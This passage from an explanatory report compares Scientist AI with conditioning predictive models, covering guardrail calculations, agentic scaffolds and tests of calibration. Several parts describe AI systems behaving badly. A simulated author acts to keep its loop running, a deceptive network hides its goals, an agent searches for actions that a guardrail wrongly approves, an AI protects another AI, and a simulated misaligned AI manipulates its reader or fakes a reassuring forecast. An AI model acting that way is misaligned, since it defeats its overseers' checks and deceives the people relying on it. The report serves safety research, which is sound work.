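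Bengio and colleagues' safety guarantee covers a single Predictor, and they leave deployments with several interacting Predictors to future work. In the newspaper example, an auditor who examined either scaffold alone would find a sensible rule and a correct forecast. The auditor would have to examine both scaffolds together to discover that a better outcome had been available.

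## Putting the predictor to work: is a simulated author an agent?

People can use a forecast about a bank just by reading it. Other jobs take many steps that somebody or something has to carry out. Suppose a laboratory has a month to develop a blood test for a new infection. Its staff could ask a predictor for one plan, read it and decide what to do. They could have a program generate many plans and keep the best one. Or they could connect the predictor to the laboratory's robots and ordering system and let a program carry out each step until the month is over.

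Whether a predictor simulating an author is an agent depends on whether one means the network, the simulated author or the whole system. These can differ widely on the three components of agency that Fornasiere and colleagues use: affordances (the available actions), goal-directedness and intelligence.

### From one plan to a running laboratory

To get a single plan, the staff give a pretrained language model a heading in the style of an experienced researcher. The model contains a lot of information about laboratory work, but it can only output tokens, and it will assign a high probability to a bad plan if a bad plan would probably come next. The simulated researcher has a goal, because each line of the plan is meant to get the test working. But that researcher can only write, and the staff can throw the plan away.

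Choosing among many plans adds a goal from outside the network. Suppose that one plan in 100 skips the check for false positives, and that such a plan always looks the fastest. If a program generates 100 plans and keeps the one that looks fastest, the chance of skipping the check rises from 1% to 63%. With 1,000 plans, it is almost certain. The preference for skipping the check comes from the ranking rule, since the network has not changed and most of the simulated researchers would have done the check.

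In the third arrangement, a program runs the model in a loop. On each pass, it gives the model the instructions and the results so far, samples the next step, carries it out and adds the outcome to the text. The simulated researcher can now order chemicals and respond to a failed experiment.

| Use | Network | Simulated researcher | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan for staff to read | Has knowledge but no preference about the test | Has a goal but can only write | People supply the goal and the actions |
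| Best of many plans | Unchanged | Unchanged | The ranking rule adds a goal |
| Loop that carries out each step | Unchanged | Has a goal and can act through the equipment | Has knowledge, a goal and the means to pursue it |

Running the model in a loop can also change which researcher it simulates, because it infers the author from text that now includes its own earlier steps. Suppose the odds that the author is careless start at 1 to 99, and a careless author is five times as likely as a careful one to skip a control experiment. After three skipped controls, the probability that the author is careless is 56%. The model may then continue the work as a careless researcher would, even though nobody has retrained it.

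### Whose goal is it?

In "Simulators", Janus distinguished the model from the characters it simulates. Murray Shanahan and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe a chatbot's behaviour as role play. On this view, the network no more wants a blood test than it wants what a villain wants in another user's story. The goal changes easily, which supports this view. If the staff generate the plan ten times, they may get ten researchers with different priorities, and the goal may disappear if they change the heading.

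*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) takes a middle position. It argues that language models can simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts, and that in those contexts they have beliefs and goals in the same sense as a robot's planning software. Such software represents where an object is and where it should end up, then picks movements to get it there. One can call the intended location a goal without deciding whether the robot really wants anything.

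Once the loop is running, the distinction between the network's goals and a simulated character's goals does little to protect the laboratory. Sampling the simulated researcher's next step and carrying it out has much the same effect as employing that researcher. If the step disables a gas alarm, the alarm stops working in either case. A simulated author with long-term aims could even treat the model and the program running it as part of its environment, and write whatever would keep the loop going.

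Distinguishing the simulated author from the network helps the staff find and fix a fault. A goal that belongs to the author should disappear when the staff replace the author, while a goal in the network should appear under many different prompts. In a simple loop, the author also has no memory outside the text, so the staff can read everything it remembers and end it by deleting the text. A goal in the network's weights would remain after either step. Changing the prompt is an imperfect test, because a deceptive network might hide its goal under most prompts.

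Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter defend a stronger claim in the 2025 paper *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe*. The intuition is that a system that copies people well will do roughly what people would do, and a month's work by an ordinary researcher does not endanger humanity. Even a malicious simulated human would be no smarter than a real one. But a simulated researcher could run at a thousand times normal speed or in ten thousand copies, and the model may also infer that the author it is simulating is a misaligned AI.

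Cohen also co-wrote the formal Scientist AI paper, in which Bengio and colleagues treat copied human drives as a danger. The two positions are compatible, since a drive can cause many problems in a laboratory without threatening human survival.

In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio cited peer preservation as evidence of such copying. An AI gains nothing obvious by protecting another AI, so he finds the behaviour hard to explain as a way of earning reward. The argument is suggestive, but today's assistants are trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from their behaviour alone which is responsible.

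### Five ways to get a goal out of a predictor

A language model can end up pursuing a goal in at least five ways, including imitation. The table shows how each applies to the laboratory and to the design of Scientist AI.

| Route to a goal | In the laboratory | Does Scientist AI's design block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model continues the notes of a researcher who wants the test to work | Mostly, because training text becomes a record of what someone wrote |
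| Predicting what came before a success | The prompt reports a working test and asks what the team did first | No, because a user can state the success as a condition |
| Planning inside the network | The network learns to plan because this improves its predictions, then plans for something else | Not directly, though the safety bound is meant to show that a dangerous case is unlikely |
| Further training | Developers reward the model when its tests work | Yes, because consequence invariance forbids it |
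| An outer loop | A program asks what each step would lead to and carries out the best one | No, because the scaffold may do this |

The staff might use the second route by writing "On 31 May the test worked, because on 1 May the team" and letting the model continue. The most likely continuation is a step that tends to come before success, so the model in effect selects steps by their results, although nobody trained it to.

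Conditioning on a report of success selects every way of getting that report, including falsifying data. If 8 teams in 100 develop a working test and another 2 falsify their data, a fifth of the reported successes are false. If only one team in 1,000 can develop a harder test, and 2 in 100 still falsify their data, about 95% are false. Prompting for a more ambitious result can therefore make cheating the most likely method.

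Planning inside the network is the most speculative of the five. A predictor has to divide limited computation among considerations, and a network that works out the effects of different divisions might predict better than one that always divides it the same way. Planning for outcomes in the laboratory is a large step beyond that. Planning inside the network would also be the hardest of the five to detect, because good predictions would not rule it out.

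The second and fifth routes don't require any flaw in the predictor, and both work better when the predictor is more accurate and honest.

### Measuring prediction and action

Bengio and colleagues distinguish predicting agents from being one, citing *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) by Margaret Li and colleagues, which describes a trade-off between the two. In that study, models that developers had turned into useful agents with human feedback were worse than pretrained models at predicting the next token in ordinary documents. The models are old by now, but if the trade-off is general, a rising loss on ordinary text would be an easily measured warning that a predictor is becoming an agent. A steady loss would be much weaker evidence that it is not, because a network might acquire a goal without losing much accuracy.

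*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models use their capabilities towards a goal that someone gives them. Its tasks required a model to gather information, make a cognitive effort and carry out a plan, and it used subtasks to estimate what each model was capable of. For example, a model would not be fully using its capabilities if it could compare two chemicals accurately but stopped at the first adequate one when told to find the best of twenty.

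Most of the models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed in this sense. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its performance on them, and prompts meant to motivate the models had only a moderate effect. This supports treating goal-directedness and intelligence as separate, which the case for Scientist AI depends on. But Everitt and colleagues measured how models pursued goals they had been assigned, so a model could score low on the test and still have a goal that nobody gave it.

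### Who does what in Scientist AI

In Scientist AI, the Explainer might write a hundred plans for the month. The Predictor would estimate how likely each plan is to produce a working test and how likely it is to cause harm, and the scaffold would choose one. Only the Predictor has to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to an independent court that judges the charges the executive brings.

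The whole system can still be an agent, but its goal is in the scaffold, as it was when the scaffold chose between bank forecasts. In the laboratory, the staff could read and change the goal, which was to have a working test by 31 May. A conditioned language model in the same loop would write a full plan with less work, but part of the goal would be the simulated author's, and the staff would have to infer it from the text. The scaffold can also combine the two approaches by taking proposals from an untrusted AI agent and using the Predictor only to check them.

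This design is awkward for research. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, Scientist AI averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right. The laboratory staff or the scaffold must therefore ask for an experiment that would help decide between them, for example by having the Predictor forecast the result under each theory. An experiment is worth running if a positive result has a 90% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under the other, but not if the chance is 50% under both, because the result wouldn't favor either theory.

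Bengio and colleagues allow searches, simulations and other tools, as long as these reduce the error in the Predictor's answer to the current question. The Predictor may use the results only as conditions, and new documents must go through contextualization first. If a learned component picks the tools, it should be judged only by how much it improves the training objective, not by its effects on the world. On a strict reading, a laboratory experiment does not qualify as a tool because it adds new evidence, whereas a permitted tool brings the Predictor closer to the right answer for the evidence it already has.

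### The guardrail's calculation

Before the scaffold releases an output, the guardrail asks the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event H in two cases, one in which the system releases the output and one in which it withholds it. It then calculates

excess = logit P(H | do(release)) − logit P(H | do(withhold))

where logit(p) is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If the result is negative, the guardrail counts it as zero. If the excess reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the output.

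The bank described earlier had a 30% chance of failing if nobody published a forecast and a 98% chance if someone published a forecast of 98%. The log-odds are −0.85 and 3.89, so the excess is about 4.7. For a sounder bank, with a 20% chance of failing without a published forecast, the excess is about 5.3. Any reasonable threshold would stop both forecasts. The table adds other cases and uses a threshold of 0.5.

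| Output | Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Excess | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 98%, original bank | 30% | 98% | 4.7 | Withhold |
| Forecast of 98%, sounder bank | 20% | 98% | 5.3 | Withhold |
| Forecast of 20%, original bank | 30% | 20% | 0 | Release |
| Step that doubles a tiny risk | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.69 | Withhold |
| Step that adds to a large risk | 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Release |

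In the last two rows, the guardrail blocks a step that adds one chance in a million but approves one that adds ten percentage points, because it uses log-odds. This makes sense if H is a catastrophe, which should never be close to 50% likely. It makes much less sense for ordinary harms, so a designer would need to choose the threshold for each particular H.

Bengio and colleagues avoid infinite log-odds by first raising probabilities below ε to ε and lowering those above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. If ε were 1 in 10,000, both probabilities in the fourth row would be rounded up to it, and the excess would be zero. The guardrail cannot detect changes in risks that stay below ε, so designers have to set ε far below the risks that concern them.

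The calculation also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. This can be false in a laboratory, for instance if a reaction is already running and the next instruction is to cool it. Bengio and colleagues say an agent needs a conservative default action for such cases. The laboratory's default might be a standard shutdown procedure, which people would have to design and test separately.

### What the guardrail can miss

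The guardrail gets its probabilities of harm from the same Predictor whose output it checks. Suppose the Predictor wrongly estimates that publishing the 98% forecast would leave the original bank with a 31% chance of failing. The excess is 0.05, so the forecast passes even with a strict threshold of 0.1.

Bengio and colleagues intend their safety bound to cover harms that require either many errors or very large ones. The bank example involves a very large error, since the Predictor returns 31% when the posterior is 98%. But one such error is enough to cause the run, so the argument that thousands of mistakes are hard to coordinate doesn't apply.

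A second problem arises even if every estimate is right. Suppose the laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident during the month, and each of 100 steps raises the log-odds by 0.09. Every step passes the check, because the threshold is 0.1. But if the increases add up, the total is 9, which multiplies the odds by about 8,100 and brings the chance of an accident to 45%.

The limit A_safe in the safety bound applies to the whole run, but Bengio and colleagues state that checking single outputs does not guarantee that the run stays within it, so someone must verify or assume that it does. One remedy is to divide the allowed increase in risk among the steps. If the whole run may at most double the odds of an accident, each of the 100 steps may raise them by about 0.7%. The Predictor would then have to estimate the odds of a rare accident very precisely.

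A budget also needs a rule for combining the increases, which do not always add up. Two chemicals that are harmless separately may be poisonous together. The guardrail can catch an order for the second chemical if its context includes the order for the first, but the formal definition makes a history of earlier outputs optional. If a different system placed the first order, the history might not include it. Bengio and colleagues leave the combination rule to whoever builds a concrete system.

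### Turning the honest predictor into an agent

For a long time Bengio presented Scientist AI as an alternative to agents. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said he could have communicated this better, and that an agent is the next step after the guardrail. The scaffold would query the Predictor for how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose actions. The host, Rob Wiblin, recalled that critics had once objected that an oracle would be too easy to turn into an agent in this way. Bengio now intends to build such an agent, and he says the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety can provide the same kind of guarantee for it.

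How the scaffold combines the two goals can greatly affect how much risk it accepts. Suppose one action has a 90% chance of producing a working test and a 99% chance of being safe, while another has chances of 99% and 95%. If the chances are independent, the first action has an 89% chance of achieving both goals and the second has a 94% chance. A scaffold that maximised this combined chance would choose the second action and accept five times the risk of harm. It would avoid this if it ruled out actions that exceed a limit on harm before comparing the benefits of the rest.

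Bengio's main concern is that the agent might learn to exploit the guardrail. If developers train the two separately and the agent is much more capable, it could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, just as users find jailbreaks. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in every 10,000 dangerous actions. An agent that searched 100,000 dangerous actions would find about ten that pass.

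Part of his answer is to have the Predictor estimate how reliable its own answers are, so that the guardrail can reject an action when the estimate of harm is untrustworthy. If this caught 99% of the mistakes, the same search would find an average of 0.1 actions that wrongly pass. But a search a hundred times larger would again find ten. Confidence estimates therefore help most if something also limits the size of the agent's search.

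The published guarantee covers only the Predictor, not agents built from it. The July 2026 revision of the formal paper, three months after the interview, still lists safety cases for such agents as future work. Bengio and colleagues also warn that training the Predictor through its own interactions with the world, with feedback on the results, would bring back the pressure that consequence invariance is meant to remove. In the interview, Bengio spoke of training the agent "in a modified way", and the agent's safety may depend largely on whether that training can also respect consequence invariance.

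The argument from rarity may not apply to agentic scaffolds either. It concerns agents that training might produce by accident, whereas a scaffold is deliberately designed to be an agent. The scaffold's safety depends on whether its goals and checks are right, so its designers again face the problem of specifying goals, which Scientist AI was supposed to avoid.

Bengio and colleagues come close to conceding this in the formal paper, where they write that defining the harmful event H well enough to withstand optimisation "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They add that H need not be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. That is a fair reply for a system that answers questions, but an agent that searches for actions to satisfy a safety goal would be optimising against its definition of H, and would tend to find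 harmful actions that H doesn't cover.

Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory. The clearest reason for that doubt so far is the gap between the guarantee for the Predictor and the guarantee for the agent. Publishing the mathematics for the agent would let outsiders check whether it closes that gap.

No such proof would stop a person from removing the safeguards. A guardrail that is separate from the Predictor is easy to inspect but also easy to delete. Bengio accepts that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could delete it, or tell the AI to fend for itself. He wants international agreements on who may control such systems, as well as technical work to make them safe.

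## Judging whether each route is capable and affordable enough

A safe design reduces risk only if people use it instead of a more dangerous one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore ask whether the finished system could do what rival systems do (performance competitiveness) and how much harder it would be to build (implementation competitiveness).

### The human ceiling

Careful conditioning tries to make the simulated author human, so a user can safely ask only for work that some group of people might conceivably have produced, because the only plausible author of anything more advanced is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues call this limit the "max human" level and put it at roughly what any group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in about five years.

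A blood test that an excellent laboratory could develop in five years is below this ceiling. If a test depends on biology that nobody could work out in that time, no prompt can make it likely that a human wrote the work. The ceiling limits the content of the work but not its speed, since a model might write in a day what would take the laboratory years.

Hubinger and colleagues accept that their method stops working at some level of capability. They hope that the first models able to transform the world will be below that level, and that people can use them to learn how to align the next ones. Even a modest request could help, such as asking the model for the work of one researcher who is always well rested and in a good mood. They also suggest asking the model what would happen if a new AI were released. A forecast that the world will look fine is worthless, because an AI that had taken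 over could fake that appearance, but a forecast of ruin would be a good reason not to release the new AI.

Predicting what a person would write may also waste some of a model's ability. Models often solve hard problems better by writing out intermediate steps, and the best steps for a model may differ from those a person would choose. For example, a model might recall thousands of papers but count badly, while a simulated researcher would divide the work to suit human memory. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious problem. The user could ask for a researcher with the model's own strengths and weaknesses, but the model might infer that such an unusual person is really an AI.

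### Asking for no more than the model can do

The *capability elicitation frontier* is the level at which a request matches the best work a model can produce. Requesting more makes the model more likely to predict text written by an AI, without improving the answer. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest listing prompts from most to least likely, measuring the quality of the answers, and stopping when quality no longer improves.

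The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a misaligned AI author had a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The quality scores are invented.

| Prompt | Weight for human authors | Quality of answer | Probability of a misaligned AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary paper | 0.1 | 52 | 0.05% |
| 2. Excellent paper | 0.01 | 64 | 0.5% |
| 3. Major advance | 0.001 | 71 | 4.8% |
| 4. Historic breakthrough | 0.0001 | 71 | 33% |
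| 5. Full solution | 0.00001 | 71 | 83% |

The user would settle on prompt 3, but only after trying prompt 4 and finding that quality had stopped rising. Each sample from prompt 4 has a 33% chance of having an AI author. Smaller steps would reduce this risk, since a sample from a prompt with a weight of 0.0005 would have only a 9% chance. Measuring quality also takes repeated samples, and ten independent samples from prompt 3 have a 39% chance of including at least one by an AI author.

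The procedure also depends on how the user measures quality. If people score the answers, a simulated AI could earn higher scores by being persuasive, and the scores might never level off. A program could do the scoring for problems with checkable answers, but much research doesn't involve such problems.

Staying on the frontier is not always safe either. Hubinger and colleagues describe three stages as models improve. At first, any prompt is safe because the model has no dangerous abilities. Later, careful conditioning may still safely bring out everything the model can do. Eventually the frontier passes the human ceiling, and no known method can safely use the model's full ability. Quality would then keep rising as requests became unsafe, so the user would also need a limit on risk. In the table, a limit of 1% would stop the user at prompt 2 and lower quality by seven points.

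A *decision transformer* would give the user finer control. It predicts an output's score before writing the output, so a user can fill in the score and request an output that scores exactly 71. A careless user could also fill in 100, a score that nothing in training earned. Hubinger and colleagues consider decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when the user is careless.

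### What limits Scientist AI

The Scientist AI Predictor is limited by its data, its prior and the available computation, not by what a human author would plausibly write. It could give a probability of 97% to a statement that no researcher would ever have written, if the evidence supported that statement.

Bengio and colleagues require every future event in their model to follow a causal mechanism that also governs something in the past. This is reasonable for physics, whose laws stay the same from year to year. But there may be almost no records of the mechanism that governs the first AI of a new kind or a new sort of political institution, so the right answer to a question about either may be very uncertain.

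The prior can also keep a correct theory's probability low. Suppose a strange but true theory starts with odds of one to a million, and each experiment multiplies those odds by ten. After three experiments the odds are one to a thousand, so a perfectly trained Predictor would give the theory a probability of about 0.1%. More computation would not change this, but three more experiments would raise the probability to 50%.

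Computation is a limit because nobody can calculate the exact posterior. Bayes' rule divides by P(E), the total probability of the evidence over all the hypotheses. The drug example had only two hypotheses, that the drug works and that it doesn't. For Scientist AI, each hypothesis must assign true or false to a vast number of statements. Even 300 statements have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program could calculate the total in about a thousand steps if each statement depended only on the one before it, but facts about the world are connected in too many ways for this shortcut to work in general.

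### The price of a sampled answer

Scientist AI therefore averages over random draws, as in the example of the 90 web pages, where four rounds in five returned 5% and the rest returned 96%. Each round needs one run of the Predictor for every intermediate statement and one for the final answer. If the Explainer adds 19 other statements that turn out not to matter, each round in that example takes 21 runs.

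| Typical error in the average | Rounds | Predictor runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 14 | 294 |
| 5 percentage points | 53 | 1,113 |
| 1 percentage point | 1,325 | 27,825 |

The Explainer might need another 400 runs to write the 20 statements, at 20 tokens per statement. A language model runs once per token, so a report of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 runs. If every run uses the same amount of compute, an answer with a typical error of 5 points uses slightly less compute than the report, while one with an error of 1 point uses about 14 times as much. If the Explainer wrote new statements for every round, it would use far more compute than the Predictor.

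Rare harms take many more rounds to estimate this way. Suppose an action causes harm only through a chain of events with a probability of one in a million. A thousand rounds would almost certainly miss the chain and return an estimate of zero, and estimating the risk to within about 10% would take 100 million rounds. If the Explainer proposed the chain, the Predictor could evaluate it separately, which would avoid nearly all of this computation. A guardrail's accuracy and the computation it needs may therefore depend heavily on whether the Explainer proposes the right danger.

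The Predictor can also give an immediate answer in a single run. A guardrail that checks thousands of steps would probably have to rely on immediate answers for most and save sampling for the suspicious ones. Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and withholding outputs when uncertainty is large. If the Predictor estimated its uncertainty accurately, too little computation would then mostly cause unnecessary refusals. They leave it to future work to measure how much error limited computation causes.

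### Using an existing model or training a new one

Conditioning is cheap to start because pretrained models already exist. In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that pretraining used the vast majority of the computation needed to train a model, and guessed that fine-tuning mostly directed abilities the model already had. If so, careful prompts might bring out most of what a fine-tuned assistant can do. But a pretrained model will fall further short of systems that get more of their ability from later training.

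According to LawZero, the strongest systems of July 2026 still went through both training stages. If the second stage only conditions the model, Hubinger and colleagues' approach is a variation on current practice. But if that stage produces something other than a predictor, developers using the approach would have to drop or substantially change it, and might lose some abilities that customers pay for.

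The greater drawback of conditioning may be the discipline it requires. Hubinger and colleagues expect rival developers to copy a successful training method, because inventing another would be expensive. Trying a different prompt costs almost nothing, so rivals have much less reason to copy the careful prompts. Even someone on a careful team might ask about their great-grandchildren, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire, and end up reading manipulative text.

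Suppose a company's 1,000 employees each send 20 prompts a day, and one prompt in 10,000 is as risky as prompt 5 in the earlier table. Those two risky prompts would produce an average of 1.7 answers a day from a simulated misaligned AI, even if the other 19,998 carried no risk. Hubinger and colleagues want safeguards that range from input filters to detailed planning of tests and releases. They call this kind of coordination one of the largest difficulties with their approach.

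Scientist AI costs more at the start because LawZero has to contextualize a corpus and train a new network on it. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data as an experiment. This would be a cheaper way to look for gains in safety and reasoning, but the result would not meet their requirement that the Predictor learn only from contextualized data.

In return, a careless prompt can do less damage, because the wording of a question would not turn the Predictor into a simulated author.

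### Bengio's claim about cost

In his April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio argued that Scientist AI could use almost all the data and techniques behind today's leading models and need not cost more. The formal paper similarly claims that a Predictor could match a language model's predictions with the same kind of network, the same dataset and the same amount of computation. The reasoning is that contextualization adds information to the text without removing any, so a Predictor that learned its task well would still have what it needs to predict ordinary text.

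This argument is stronger on what a finished Predictor could do than on the cost of training one, and Bengio and colleagues have not tested it. If the network had to evaluate five explanatory statements for every record, each as long as the record itself, it would process six times as much text. The extra processing might be worthwhile if the explanations helped the network learn more from each record, but only an experiment can show whether it is.

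Bengio also thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would presumably be investing more in the idea if it were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small changes to their current methods. The first reason no longer applies, because the paper came out in the summer of 2026. Wiblin suggested that a company falling behind might have more reason to gamble on a new method, and Bengio found this plausible.

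### LawZero's resources and schedule

LawZero started with $30 million, which Bengio expected to cover about 18 months of work, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). By April 2026 it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA for training and testing the main components of Scientist AI.

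The September commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars is much larger. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported that Canada would contribute 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros. LawZero plans to use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the companies Hypertec and 5C.

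Even the full amount would not pay for a model on the scale of the leading companies' systems, which cost billions of dollars according to the interview. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as planning to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for training at that scale. He told Wiblin that LawZero needed to speed up its engineering over "the coming year or two". The first working products are due in 2027, but a product demonstration would not necessarily use a model as capable as the leading ones.

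### Could Scientist AI arrive too late?

Wiblin reports that critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter, because the leading systems are improving so fast and are so expensive to match. Bengio told *The Guardian*, as cited by TRT World, that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. This strengthens the objection, because LawZero would have to keep up with companies that keep improving their agents.

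A weaker Predictor might still be safe if it returned "unknown" whenever it could not judge an action. But if it returned "unknown" for 40% of an agent's actions, the guardrail would have to block all of those actions, and customers would be tempted to switch it off.

Bengio replies that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable and that he sees no better path, so not trying would be irrational. He also thinks relying only on patching current systems would be foolish. These are good reasons to fund the work, but they don't make it more likely to finish in time. Reusing existing data and techniques would be a better answer to the critics, if it works as Bengio expects.

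Conditioning can also come too late, even though language models already exist. Hubinger and colleagues warn that by the time a model could predict a full solution to AI safety, there would be very little time left to use it, because other developers would soon have equally capable models.

Researchers would have even less time to develop either route if AI systems started designing their own successors. According to Wiblin, the leading companies are trying to reach that point as soon as possible. Bengio's most urgent request to them is that they not let an untrusted AI design the next generation.

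## Testing both routes on today's models

A laboratory could start testing both approaches now with an openly available pretrained model. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B would suit, because its developers have also published checkpoints from its later training. The conditioning route can use that model unchanged. For Scientist AI, the laboratory could fine-tune a copy on contextualized text to return probabilities for statements. This copy would only be a stand-in, because LawZero wants a Predictor that has learned from contextualized data alone. A bad result from it would therefore be weaker evidence against Scientist AI than the same result from a network trained from scratch on such data.

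### Are the forecasts calibrated?

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To test this, the laboratory would collect several hundred yes-or-no questions whose answers were settled after the training data ends, and ask them without internet access. The Scientist AI stand-in would return the probability of each statement. The language model would continue a careful analyst's report dated after the event, and the laboratory would record the probabilities the model gives to the words that answer the question.

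The laboratory should measure accuracy as well as calibration. If 30% of the events happen, a forecaster that always answers 30% is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. Its Brier score, the average squared error, is 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

If the stand-in assigned a 95% probability to each of 100 statements about unrelated events and only 80 turned out to be true, it would be doing worse than a calibrated forecaster almost ever would. Such a result would count against Scientist AI, whose guardrail relies on confident answers, but it would not show whether the training or the posterior caused the error. If the analyst's forecasts were no more accurate than a random blogger's, that would count against conditioning, which depends on choosing a good author.

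The models trained only on text from before 1914 or 1931 would allow a much larger test, since we already know the answers to thousands of questions about later events. The laboratory would first have to check that the models' training data contains no text from after the cutoff.

Most published results are about the strongest assistants, which are neither pure predictors nor conditioned language models. *Foresight Arena* (2026) summarizes the early work. In 2023, Schoenegger and Park found that GPT-4 did not do significantly better than always answering 50%. In 2024, an ensemble of twelve models matched a crowd of 925 people. On ForecastBench, a regularly updated benchmark, the best early models had a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate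 forecasts, scored 0.096.

By 2026 the gap was small. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the ForecastBench leaderboard of 20 April 2026. The leaderboard uses an index based on the Brier score, and a higher index is better.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 63.9 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| Cassi ensemble, adjusted with crowd forecasts | 61.5 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
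| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, given crowd forecasts | 61.5 | 75.6 | 67.8 |

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. This doesn't establish that they were equal, since a test with few questions can miss a real difference. The result also comes from the system's own makers. On the April leaderboard, the 95% intervals for the superforecasters and the best AI system do not overlap.

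These scores combine calibration with accuracy, so they do not show how often a system's 95% forecasts come true. The two AI systems in the table also had help from human crowd forecasts. The laboratory would have to withhold those forecasts to find out how well a predictor does by itself.

### How much does repetition change the answer?

LawZero's flat-Earth argument implies that a thousand copies of a claim should barely change an answer in factual syntax. The laboratory can test this by inventing claims that no other text bears on, such as that a fictional alloy melts below 500°C. It would then train two small models from scratch on the same corpus, one with the text contextualized and one without, and repeat this with more or fewer pages asserting the claim.

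As in the example of the 90 web pages, the right answer depends on whether the pages are independent. Suppose the claim starts at even odds, and the corpus contains one measurement whose result is 20 times as likely if the claim is false. Suppose also that an author is twice as likely to assert the claim if it is true. One article then gives odds of 2/20, or a probability of 9%, and adding copies of that article should not change the probability. Ten independent articles give odds of 1,024/20, or 98%.

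The table shows invented results for two such models. The contextualized model answers in factual syntax, while the plain-text model continues a metallurgist's report on the alloy.

| Pages asserting the claim | Right answer | Plain-text model | Contextualized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 article | 9% | 15% | 10% |
| 10 copies of it | 9% | 48% | 11% |
| 100 copies | 9% | 86% | 12% |
| 1,000 copies | 9% | 97% | 14% |
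| 5 independent articles | 62% | 35% | 55% |
| 10 independent articles | 98% | 47% | 93% |

The laboratory would measure two changes in log-odds. Going from one article to 1,000 copies of it should add nothing, but it adds 5.2 for the plain-text model and 0.4 for the contextualized one. Going from one article to ten independent ones should add 6.2, but it adds 1.6 for the plain-text model and 4.8 for the contextualized one. The plain-text model gives nearly the same answer for ten copies as for ten independent articles, which suggests that its answer depends on the number of pages, regardless of their source.

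These numbers would support contextualization. If 1,000 copies moved both models' answers by similar amounts, that would count against it. So would a contextualized model that answered 5% in every row, because 5% is the answer from the measurement alone and the model would be ignoring what people wrote. The laboratory should also train a third model on plain text with source tags. If that model did as well as the contextualized one, the extra work of rewriting the text would have added nothing. If copies moved the answer no matter which author the prompt described, that would count against conditioning.

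A model might also learn to give the right percentage without using it anywhere else. The laboratory could check this by asking whether a pan made of the alloy would survive in a furnace at 600°C. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) similarly asks about a fact's causes and consequences as well as the fact itself. It trained models with reinforcement learning to accept invented facts in a prompt, then tested them on 50 false claims from two public datasets. Models from three families accepted 74% to 100% of the claims without citing the prompt. This suggests that models can learn to reason from a stated condition even when it comes from an unfamiliar source, as Scientist AI requires. It also suggests that one false "fact" could affect many of a model's answers.

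*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) comes closer to the page-count test. Krestnikov trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the share of probability the models gave to the correct solution, counting every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50%.

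When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for them. When every error followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, so the model did not favour the truth. A popular misconception is more like the consistent rule than the random errors, which is a reason to expect ordinary training to reproduce it. The evidence is limited because the models were small, these comparisons used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and correct solutions did slightly better than those following a false rule of a different design.

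Krestnikov also shows that comparing each correct solution with only one wrong one can mislead, since it gave the same model an apparent success rate of 87.4%. In the alloy test, the laboratory should therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways to say that the claim is true, and separately those of all the ways to say that it is false.

### Can a model sample explanations in the right proportions?

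To recognize that pages are copies, Scientist AI needs its Explainer to propose copying as an explanation about as often as the evidence warrants. An early experiment on this kind of sampling is by Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. One of their examples gives a model the opening "The cat was hungry" and the ending "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and asks for the missing middle, such as "She ate a mouse". With X for the opening, Y for the ending and Z for a possible middle, the posterior is

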